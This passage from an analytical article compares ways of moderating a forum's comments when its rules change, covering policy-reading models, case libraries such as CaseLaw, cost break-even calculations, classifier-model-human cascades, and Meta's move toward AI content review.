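| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model before policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% score is low partly because the model must be right under every policy at once. If there were five policies and the model's mistakes on them were independent, it would be right on about 86% of decisions under each one. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy under a single policy is unknown.

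Training the model to read policies raised this score by 14 points, but F1 on the other two tests by less than three. The larger gain comes from an internal test for which OpenAI supplied the policies and the labels as well as the model, so a forum with its own rule may see less benefit. The comparison with gpt-5-thinking also depends on the test, since gpt-5-thinking did better on ToxicChat.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, particularly on complex risks. The forum has 40,000 labelled comments, so its own classifier may be better, at least until the rule changes. After a change, the policy reader removes the need to relabel the training data, which reduces the cost of the exemption from about $22,000 to about $13,200, excluding running costs.

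### Small models that read a policy

Models that write out their reasoning are too slow for live chat. *Decision models* avoid this by returning scores for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The company Musubi released one, PolicyLM-1.7B, in October 2026. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, explain that it reads a platform's policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several categories in one pass. Their post covers the model's speed and uses but gives no accuracy figures. They wrote it for ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools and launched the model jointly with Musubi.

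Musubi also has a smaller model, PolicyLM-1B. Users can either score text against a fixed list of harms or type in their own category names and short rules, according to *PolicyLM-1B*, a page by the hosting company Baseten. A short rule leaves little room for an exemption with worked examples. *CoPE* describes a larger policy reader, with 9 billion parameters, that responds in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Its makers have since added a decision model, CoPE-B-S1, which answers many policy questions in one pass. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) calls it the most "policy-steerable" model of its size, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

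### Turning the rule into a checklist

Several narrow questions may be easier for a model than one broad question. Girón and colleagues' xList-Hate, which usually held up better on outside data than ordinary training did, has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post. They include whether the post targets someone for a protected characteristic, whether it contains a slur, and whether the speaker endorses the hostile words or only quotes them. The model answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't influence another, and no prompt asks whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no branches, then converts the ten answers into a label.

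On HateXplain, Gemma 3 27B had a ROC AUC of 0.605 when the researchers asked it directly whether posts were hate speech, and 0.802 with the checklist. Not all of that gain comes from splitting the question, because the checklist prompts also contained explanations and worked examples, and the researchers had fitted the tree to labels from other hate speech datasets.

The tree needs labels because it has to learn which combinations of answers count as a violation. Girón and colleagues preferred a learned tree to a handwritten formula because every dataset defines violations differently. The forum has a single written rule, so it could write the formula itself and change it without new labels.

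The forum would have to choose the questions carefully. It might ask whether a comment contains an insult, whether the target is a public figure, and whether the insult concerns public conduct, and allow the comment if all three answers are yes. "The minister is an idiot for cancelling the buses, and so are you, Dave" would then pass, although it also insults another member. The forum should instead ask whether the comment insults anyone who is not a public figure, and whether it insults a public figure for anything other than public conduct. A yes to either question would make the comment a violation.

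### Does the model apply the rule it receives?

A language model has learned some notion of harassment before it sees the forum's rule. Editing the rule is useful only if the model follows it where it differs from that notion.

Barreto and colleagues at eBay tested this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 tweets from Davidson's hate speech data and 500 health claims. They first asked each model to remove or allow every item without a rule, and treated the answers as the model's default. Then they gave it either a more lenient rule or a stricter one. For tweets, the lenient rule removes only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, and the strict rule removes anything that might offend. They counted how many of the model's removals became permissions under the lenient rule, and how many permissions became removals under the strict rule.

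The share that changed ranged from 10.2%, for Llama under the strict rule on health claims, to 80.0%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a platform can write its policy correctly, put it in the right place and still fail to get it applied to a predictable subset of cases.

The conclusion may be right, but the measure is flawed because it counts every unchanged answer as resistance, even when the new rule calls for the same answer. Llama allowed 127 tweets by default. The paper's percentages imply that 99 of them were neither hateful nor offensive according to the dataset, and under the researchers' own scheme the strict rule allows those tweets too. Separating the two groups gives a different picture:

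| Llama under the strict rule for tweets | Harmless tweets removed, of 99 | Hateful or offensive tweets removed, of 28 | Share changed, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 37 | 24 | 48.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples labelled under the rule | 5 | 22 | 21.3% |

Fine-tuning increased the number of tweets the model classified correctly under the rule from 86 to 116 of the 127. This supports OpenAI's view that labels can still teach a model more than the policy text alone. Barreto and colleagues, however, read the fall from 48.0% to 21.3% as a sign that fine-tuning had made the model harder to steer.

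The paper also breaks the results down by type of content, so it is possible to look only at items where the rule does call for a different answer:

| Rule | Items that should change | Llama changed | Mistral changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, tweets | Offensive tweets it had removed | 67% | 82% |
| Strict, tweets | Offensive tweets it had allowed | 88% | 100% (13 tweets) |
| Lenient, health | Partly true claims it had removed | 85% | 87% |
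| Strict, health | Partly true claims it had allowed | 16% | 64% |
| Strict, health | False claims it had allowed | 17% | 83% |

Llama usually failed to apply the strict health rule. In the other cases, the models changed about two-thirds or more of the answers they should have. That is better than the headline figures suggest, but it still leaves many mistakes.

The models also changed answers that should have stayed the same. Under the lenient rule for tweets, Mistral allowed 55% of the hateful tweets it had previously removed, and Llama 23%. Both allowed more than 60% of the false health claims they had previously removed. Some of these changes may be correct, since Davidson's hate speech label covers more than dehumanisation. But if the forum exempts insults to ministers, such a model might also allow more insults to ordinary members.

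Both models are small and not recent, and larger ones may follow rules more closely. Small models trained specifically to follow a supplied policy also make mistakes. *Railz*, the developer's description of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, reports a score of 75% on pairs where the content stays the same but a change of policy should reverse the verdict.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested larger and newer models on 4,000 Bluesky posts and varied how much of the platform's policy they received. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so smaller differences between models could easily be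 due to chance.

In the same experiment, 95% to 96% of each model's answers stayed the same when the policy text became more or less detailed. The models may still have used the text, because most posts are clearly harmless or clearly violating under any version. The text matters mainly for borderline posts. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. The forum's exemption would depend on whether a model applies the definition or the exceptions.

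Training a model for safety can make it worse at following a new policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training a model to accept different policies doesn't always solve the problem. Shieldstral's developers trained it that way, but it flagged 34% of the random posts, compared with 10% for its base model. OpenAI's policy training did improve its model, so a forum can't tell from a description of a model's training whether the model will follow the forum's rule.

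### Wording, repeated runs and a test for the forum

Two versions of a policy that mean the same thing to a person may affect a model differently. Girón and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing parts of a hate speech definition substantially changed models' predictions. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that language models are sensitive to formatting, prompt length and where the relevant information appears in the prompt. They also warn that a model may classify the same content differently when it receives an identical prompt twice. If a second run changed the verdict on 1% of the forum's comments, the verdicts on 10,000 comments a day would depend on chance, as many as violated the old rule.

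ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) announces a workshop where people could bring a section of their rules with three to five examples and run them through several models. A few examples can show that a clause is ambiguous, but measuring how well a model follows a rule takes hundreds.

To test its exemption, the forum could label 900 comments that its old classifier has flagged. About 200 of them would be insults that the new rule allows, another 200 would still be violations, and the remaining 500 would be comments that were harmless all along. Three labels for each comment would cost $450. The forum would then run the policy reader with the old text and the new text and count the three groups separately:

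| Comments | Right answer, old text | Right answer, new text | Model that follows the exemption | Model that merely becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 newly allowed insults | Violating | Allowed | 180 change | 180 change |
| 200 remaining violations | Violating | Violating | 10 change | 80 change |
| 500 harmless comments | Allowed | Allowed | 5 change | 5 change |

The last two columns are invented, but they show why the forum needs all three groups. If it looked only at newly allowed insults, the two models would seem equally good. Running each text twice would show how many answers change by chance, and running a paraphrase of the new text would show how many depend on its wording.

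This test contains only comments that the old classifier flagged, so it can't measure how many violations the policy reader misses. The forum still needs a random gold set for that, and labelling it under the new rule costs as much as before.

### Keeping the rule in a library of cases

Instead of describing the rule, a platform can store decided examples and judge each new post by the most similar ones. Lu and colleagues built such a system, CaseLaw, for Xiaohongshu, where users' posts are called notes. It judges a new note in five steps:

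1. A model called NoteCap describes the note in a fixed format. It copies out the six to eight most suspicious passages and adds the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
2. Another model converts this description into an embedding, so that the system can compare it with others by meaning.
3. The system finds the 16 stored cases whose embeddings are most similar to the note's, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
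4. Each of these cases has its own similarity threshold. If the note is at least that similar to the case, the case casts one vote for its label.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If two labels tie, the one whose voting cases are more similar on average wins. If no case reaches its threshold, the note goes to a person.

No language model judges the note after the search, so the outcome depends on the stored labels. Each stored case has its own threshold because some cases are better guides than others. A stored violation that depends on a subtle hint will resemble many harmless notes, so it needs a high threshold.

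Suppose the forum used this method with five cases instead of 16, and a member posted "The transport minister is an idiot for cancelling the night buses":

| Stored case | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mayor is a moron for closing the pool" | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes | Violating | Allowed |
| "Our education minister is a clown, look at her budget" | 0.88 | 0.82 | Yes | Violating | Allowed |
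| "Dave is an idiot for cancelling quiz night" | 0.84 | 0.85 | No | Violating | Violating |
| "The minister was wrong to cancel the night buses" | 0.83 | 0.80 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Whoever planned this meeting is an idiot" | 0.79 | 0.78 | Yes | Violating | Violating |

Under the old labels, the vote is three to one against allowing the comment. Once moderators have relabelled the cases about the mayor and the education minister, it is three to one in favour. If they had found only the case about the mayor, the vote would have been two to two, and the comment would have been allowed only because the two "allowed" cases are more similar to it on average (0.87 against 0.835).

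With a library, the forum can also respond to a new insult the same day by adding examples of it. One new example may not be enough, because it has only one vote and older examples may outvote it.

### The Xiaohongshu experiment

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on MFO-RedNotes, their dataset of 50,000 notes about hostility between men and women. They used 40,000 notes as the library and training data, 5,000 to set the thresholds and 5,000 for testing. Moderators had labelled every note as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. The revised policy exempted content such as constructive advice and personal sadness about a relationship, which changed the labels of 10,000 notes. Lu and colleagues then updated the labels in CaseLaw's library and left its models unchanged.

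The researchers compared it with several alternatives. Three of them used the same 35-billion-parameter language model, which received the policy alone, received similar cases from a library that nobody updated, or went through full fine-tuning. They also tested Llama Guard and Class-RAG. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels:

| Method | Old policy | Revised policy |
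|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
| Similar cases, library not updated | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 or 12. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, but its score suggests that they did not. Without retraining, a model with 76.6% recall would still be right on about 76.6% of the 80% of notes whose labels stayed the same, or 61% of all notes. On the other 20% it would mostly repeat the old label, but some of its former mistakes would now be correct, which could add up to five points. The reported 65.6% is within that range. The estimate is rough because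 the reported recall weights each risk level equally, but a model retrained on the new labels should have scored much closer to 76.6%.

If so, the result after the policy change compares a system that received thousands of new labels with one that received none. It shows that an outdated model does badly and that CaseLaw can use new labels without training, but not that CaseLaw would beat a retrained classifier by 17 points. The comparison under the old policy is fairer because both methods had the same labels. CaseLaw led by about seven points there, which is still a substantial advantage, though it was measured on one dataset from the company that built the system.

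The written policy alone also worked poorly in this experiment. With only the policy in its prompt, the model averaged about 50% under the old rule, far below the same model after fine-tuning. The boundaries between four risk levels are probably harder to put into words than the forum's single exemption.

Class-RAG, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses an editable library of safe and unsafe examples. Lu and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned language model that takes the retrieved examples and the policy as input and generates a verdict. Chen and colleagues intended edits to the library to correct the model's behaviour immediately. After the policy change, its precision and recall fell slightly further than the fine-tuned model's. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they updated the library. If they did not, the fall has the same explanation as before. If they did,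 the model's earlier training must have outweighed the new examples, which can't happen in CaseLaw because the labels decide the vote directly.

Retrieved examples can also mislead a model. In the Bluesky experiment, models that received ten typical examples for each category did about as well as with the written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini 3.5). When they instead received the ten examples most similar to the post being classified, performance dropped sharply because they flagged too many posts. The researchers drew all the similar examples from posts that Bluesky had moderated and added only ten safe posts, so a harmless post appeared next to dozens of violations that resembled it. A library also needs harmless cases that look like violations, which people have to find and label.

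CaseLaw's repeatability depends on the description step. Lu and colleagues had four models describe the same 5,000 notes five times each, and checked whether the five most similar cases changed. For safe notes, they changed 16.8% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.6% with GPT-6.1-sol and 22.6% with Qwen 3.8 Max, but never with NoteCap. To get that stability, the company had to train NoteCap on 100,000 human-annotated notes in the fixed format. A platform needs to do this only once, but it is more annotation than the forum has ever paid for.

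### What the library costs to keep

Moving the rule into a library saves the forum only the $20 cost of refitting. Moderators would still have to reread the 16,000 cases labelled "violating", again for $8,800. If the forum searched for the affected cases instead of rereading them all, any it missed would keep their old labels, which would still influence decisions on new posts.

Each corrected case in the library takes effect immediately, so the forum's moderators could start with the cases that the system retrieves most often and correct the rest over the following weeks. A trained classifier would repeat the old mistakes until its next training run.

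Lu and colleagues also measured how the library's make-up affects macro F1. Each row changes one feature of the full library in the first row:

| Library | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 cases, labels balanced, no near-duplicates | 83.8 |
| 20,000 cases | 78.4 |
| 5,000 cases | 72.3 |
| 1,000 cases | 64.0 |
| Most common label four times as frequent as the rarest | 76.5 |
| Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |
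| Half the cases have a near-duplicate | 76.3 |

A small library is a poor substitute for a large one, so the forum can't avoid the cost by storing a few hundred well-chosen examples. A rule change can also unbalance the library. The forum's 40,000 examples contain 24,000 harmless comments and 16,000 violations, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. After the exemption, they contain 32,000 harmless comments and 8,000 violations, a ratio of 4 to 1. In Lu and colleagues' test, that degree of imbalance lowered performance by seven points, although their library had four labels instead of two. To restore the balance, the forum would have to remove harmless cases, which shrinks the library, or find and label thousands of new violations.

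The thresholds depend on labels too. The researchers set each case's threshold by counting the violations it helped catch and the safe notes it wrongly flagged among the 5,000 notes reserved for this. After a rule change, some of those notes are mislabeled, so moderators have to correct their labels before anyone can set the thresholds again.

New cases also need checking. Xiaohongshu collects notes from live moderation in a separate store, and moderators review a sample from each batch. The batch enters the library only if at least 95% of the sampled labels match the moderators' judgement under the current policy. On the forum, where 99% of comments are harmless, a batch could pass that test even if every violation were mislabelled as harmless. The forum would have to sample the violations and the harmless comments separately.

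Even a well-kept library may flag too much ordinary traffic. Under the revised policy, CaseLaw gave 12% of safe notes a risk label. At that rate, the forum would get about 119,000 wrong flags a day, compared with 5,000 violations under the new rule. The test notes were all about a contentious subject, so most of the forum's comments should be easier to classify, but the forum would need labels from its own traffic to measure how much easier.

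## Choosing between retraining, prompting and human review

A forum that puts its rule in a prompt doesn't have to relabel training data when the rule changes, but it pays for a large model to process the rule with every comment. A small trained classifier costs almost nothing per comment but thousands of dollars each time the rule changes. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many comments arrive between rule changes.

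### The break-even point

If a policy-reading model costs $0.0002 more per comment than a small trained classifier, the difference at 1,000,000 comments a day is $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. That would pay for between three and four retrainings at $20,000 each.

However, switching saves only the $8,800 or so that relabelling cost, because the other steps of a rule change remain. If the forum receives *N* comments a day, pays *d* extra for each and saves *s* per change of rules, the two options cost the same at

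365 × *N* × *d* / *s*

changes a year. For the forum this is 8.3. With 120,000 comments a day, it would be one.

Published prices give a range around the assumed $0.0002. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a page on a marketplace for AI models, lists the smaller of OpenAI's policy readers at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) gives $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive general model. It also lists a rate of $0.01 for input that the service has cached from earlier requests, and half price for batch processing. The table assumes 100 tokens for each comment and 300 for the model's reasoning and answer:

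| Model and length of policy | Cost per comment | Every comment, per year | Break-even changes per year | 5% of comments, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, 600 tokens, batch | $0.00011 | $40,000 | 4.6 | $2,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 600 tokens | $0.00014 | $52,000 | 5.9 | $2,600 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 600 tokens | $0.00022 | $80,000 | 9.1 | $4,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 10,000 tokens, cached | $0.00026 | $95,000 | 10.8 | $4,700 |
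| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 10,000 tokens | $0.00085 | $309,000 | 35 | $15,500 |

Running the small classifier costs about $3,000 a year at the speed assumed for training, too little to affect these figures much. A long policy in the prompt changes them a lot unless the provider discounts repeated text.

Errors can matter more than prices. Suppose each wrong removal costs the forum 10 cents in appeals and lost goodwill. If the policy reader applies the exemption for insults to public figures three weeks sooner than a retrained classifier, it prevents 84,000 wrong removals and saves $8,400. That roughly doubles the saving per change and lowers the break-even point to about four changes a year. But if the policy reader wrongly flags an extra 0.1% of innocent comments, the 990 additional errors a day cost $36,000 a year. The forum should compare both models' wrong flags on its own traffic before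 it compares prices.

### Small classifier, larger model, person

The last column of the table suggests a way to avoid most of the cost. If a small classifier passes only the highest-scoring 5% of comments to the large model, the extra cost falls from $73,000 a year to $3,650. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes the general design, in which a small model decides the cases where its confidence is high, a larger model takes the rest, and a person decides those where the larger model's confidence is low.

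In the simplest version for the forum, people would read everything that the large model flags. The monitoring example assumed that the 50,000 highest-scoring comments contain 9,500 of the day's 10,000 violations. Suppose the large model catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent comments, which are harder than average. Reviewers then make the same errors as the forum's annotators, missing 20% of violations and wrongly marking 1% of innocent comments:

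| After this layer | Comments still flagged | Violations among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 50,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 19% |
| Large model | 10,575 | 8,550 | 86% | 81% |
| Person | 6,860 | 6,840 | 68% | 99.7% |

Precision improves at every layer, but recall can only fall, because later layers can't recover violations that earlier ones dropped. The reviewers remove nearly all the wrong flags but also release 1,710 real violations. At 30 seconds a comment and $20 an hour, they cost about $1,760 a day, compared with $10 for the large model.

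Running the large model on every comment would recover some of the 500 violations that the small classifier drops. If it caught 90% of them, the forum would pay about 42 cents for each extra violation caught. It would probably catch fewer, since these violations look the most harmless, and it would also wrongly flag some of the other 949,500 comments, which are innocent. A forum would probably pay 42 cents to catch a threat but might not for a spam link.

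A deployed system's first pass can miss many unsafe posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, human annotators found that nearly 35% of Bluesky posts resembling moderated ones were unsafe and had escaped the platform's moderation. The researchers chose the posts for that resemblance, so the share among all posts would be far lower.

Whether the small classifier needs retraining also depends on how the rules change. After the exemption, it keeps passing on insults to ministers, but the large model has the new text and allows them, so the forum can put off retraining. If the forum instead banned posting another member's workplace, the small classifier would score those comments as harmless and the large model would never receive them, however clear its instructions. A widened rule therefore requires new training examples or another route to the large model, such as a keyword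 search. The forum could estimate how many violations it was missing by reviewing a daily random sample of the dropped comments.

### Layered systems at Google and TikTok

Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe an early system of this kind that looked for sexually suggestive and similar images among 400 million image ads collected over 30 days. It selected images that resembled known violations, came from accounts with past violations or scored highly on older models. After it removed duplicates and sampled from the rest, a large model reviewed about 400,000 images, or 0.1% of the total. The system then copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violating.

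The pipeline labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image ads under that policy. The doubled recall is relative to the older model, because the paper doesn't report what share of all violations the pipeline found. Copying verdicts saves money, but one wrong verdict on a widely reused image applies to every copy.

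*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's newer system, which compares each new video with a bank of "seed" videos chosen as typical of high-risk content. This filter sends only 2.5% of videos to a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, which classifies them. In a live experiment on 12 kinds of violation, automatic enforcement actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. The paper reports that the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video, although running it on 2.5% of videos should by itself take about 2.5%.

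The large model's best F1 was 61.3, compared with 36.8 for an older kind of classifier. But the 50,000 test videos were a random sample of what the filter had passed, so the score doesn't account for violations the filter missed. On the forum, the same kind of test would give a recall of 90% when the real figure was 86%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may cause missed violations. Staff can add examples of newly banned content to the seed bank without any retraining, which is an advantage over a trained first layer.

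### When to ask a person

Reading every flag is expensive, so the forum should send people only the decisions where their time is worth the cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong, *e* the chance that the reviewer is wrong, *M* the cost of a mistake and *R* the cost of a review. Review pays when

(*p* − *e*) × *M* > *R*.

A 30-second review costs the forum about 17 cents. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and a mistake costs $1, the forum should send a comment to a person when the model has more than a 22% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs $50, as a missed threat might, the cutoff falls to about 5%. If a mistake costs 10 cents, review always costs more than it saves.

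The rule works only if the forum can estimate *p*. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, trained a simple model to predict when a large one is wrong, using the probabilities behind the large model's answer and its stated confidence. The large model can also label a case as having too little evidence or an unclear definition. They suggest sending cases with too little evidence to senior reviewers and using those with unclear definitions to improve the policy. The forum could use the unclear cases to find gaps in its guideline.

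For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's 2022 test set, the paper reports a cost of $38 with this method, $132 with the best simple rule and $127 with trusting the model every time. However, its formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, because it leaves out the cost of the avoided mistake and then also subtracts that cost from the total. If the benefit is counted once, the paper's figures imply a cost of about $120 with the method and more than $200 with the simple rule. The method is clearly better than the simple rule but saves little compared with no review. This is because the researchers set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake, so review saves money only when a decision is probably wrong.

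A model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its decisions are right. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* tested two decision models, Jev and Laya. Jev's confidence scores were useful for choosing cases for review in several settings but were not consistently accurate as probabilities. Laya's were less useful for finding errors. The forum should use its own labelled comments to check that decisions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

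### Matching the method to the rule

A forum needn't make one choice for all its rules. The thresholds in this table come from the running example:

| Criterion | Retrain a small classifier | Use a policy reader | Use people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of rules | Fewer than about eight a year | More than that | The rule is new and its hard cases are unsettled |
| Volume | Millions of comments a day | About 120,000 a day or fewer, even with one change a year | A few hundred decisions a day |
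| Base rate | High enough to supply thousands of training examples | Too low to collect them | So low that staff can read every flag |
| Harm of a mistake | Pennies, as with most spam | Dollars | Much more, as with threats or account bans |
| Time to decide | Milliseconds | Under a second to several seconds | Minutes to days |
| Explanation | A score is enough | The user needs to know which clause applied | Somebody must answer for the decision |

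These criteria often conflict. A threat in live chat needs both speed and care, so the small classifier could hide it immediately, and the large model and then a person could decide whether to restore it. A very low base rate makes training examples scarce, but it also makes most flags wrong, so a policy reader would still need a good filter in front of it.

On Bluesky posts, prompting with examples instead of the written policy made open models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for the strongest commercial ones. A forum may not need the strongest models for ordinary traffic. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of moderation under changing rules, found that mid-sized models offered a workable balance of performance and cost.

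Policy readers can also support the people who review the hard cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that point reviewers to the relevant clause and give reasons, but leave the judgement to the reviewer. This may save time, but reviewers may accept a wrong verdict if the model gives a persuasive reason for it. The forum should measure that effect by hiding the model's answer from reviewers in a sample of cases.

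### Meta's move to AI review

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing more advanced AI into enforcement. It said the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and that people would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. By June AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, instead describes a plan for AI to handle more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of the year.

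Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian on 25 November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that users find mistakes harder to correct than before. An insider quoted by The Decoder complained that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

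Stories of wrongful bans are weaker evidence against the new systems than they seem. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who lost accounts with nearly a million followers. It also describes a petition from more than 60,000 users demanding explanations and human review of appeals. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about.

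Meta's averages and the employees' complaints could both be right. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of decisions in every language. If AI is wrong in 7% of decisions in languages that make up 90% of the workload, and in 24% of decisions in the rest, its average error rate is 8.7%. AI would then make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall, but more than twice as many in the languages that make up the other 10%. These error rates are invented, but no overall average could rule them out.

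Measuring the error rates of people and AI in each language, on the same randomly selected items, would settle this. Experts who had not supplied the models' training labels would judge every item without knowing whether a person or AI had made each decision. Their independence matters because, according to The Decoder, the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers and may share their mistakes.

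Such a test can be small if the gap is as wide as in the example. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 24% takes about 110 decisions from each side per language. With three experts judging each decision at the forum's rates, that is about $110 per language, though real experts would cost more. Confirming an improvement from 10% to 8.7% would take about 7,900 decisions from each side. The sample should include content that neither side removed, because a test limited to removals would not measure missed violations.

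Prevalence figures don't settle the choice either. Meta credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. But Meta had said in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so the change in measurement may explain part of the fall.

### What platforms disclose about their errors

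Meta first published its worldwide enforcement precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The figure was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The same report said that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but that figure is low mostly because Meta removes so little. If the running forum removed everything its classifier flagged, it would wrongly remove fewer than 1% of comments, although more than half of its removals would be wrong.

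Meta's overview of its mid-2026 precision figures doesn't break them down by language or separate AI decisions from human ones, so outsiders can't use them to check the 13% claim.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded soon after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues accept that the new models could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers from some of the worst material. They ask Meta to publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, in a form that shows performance across cultures and conflict zones. They also want independent oversight and regular audits of the models' actual performance.

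The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Those languages include Polish and Greek but not Arabic or Hindi, so the requirement leaves out many of the users the employees' complaint concerns.

A platform could cheaply publish precision for each language by sampling its own removals. Recall costs more to measure. At the forum's rates, labelling the 29,000 random comments needed to detect a ten-point fall in recall costs about $4,800, and the forum would need a separate sample for each language it reports on.
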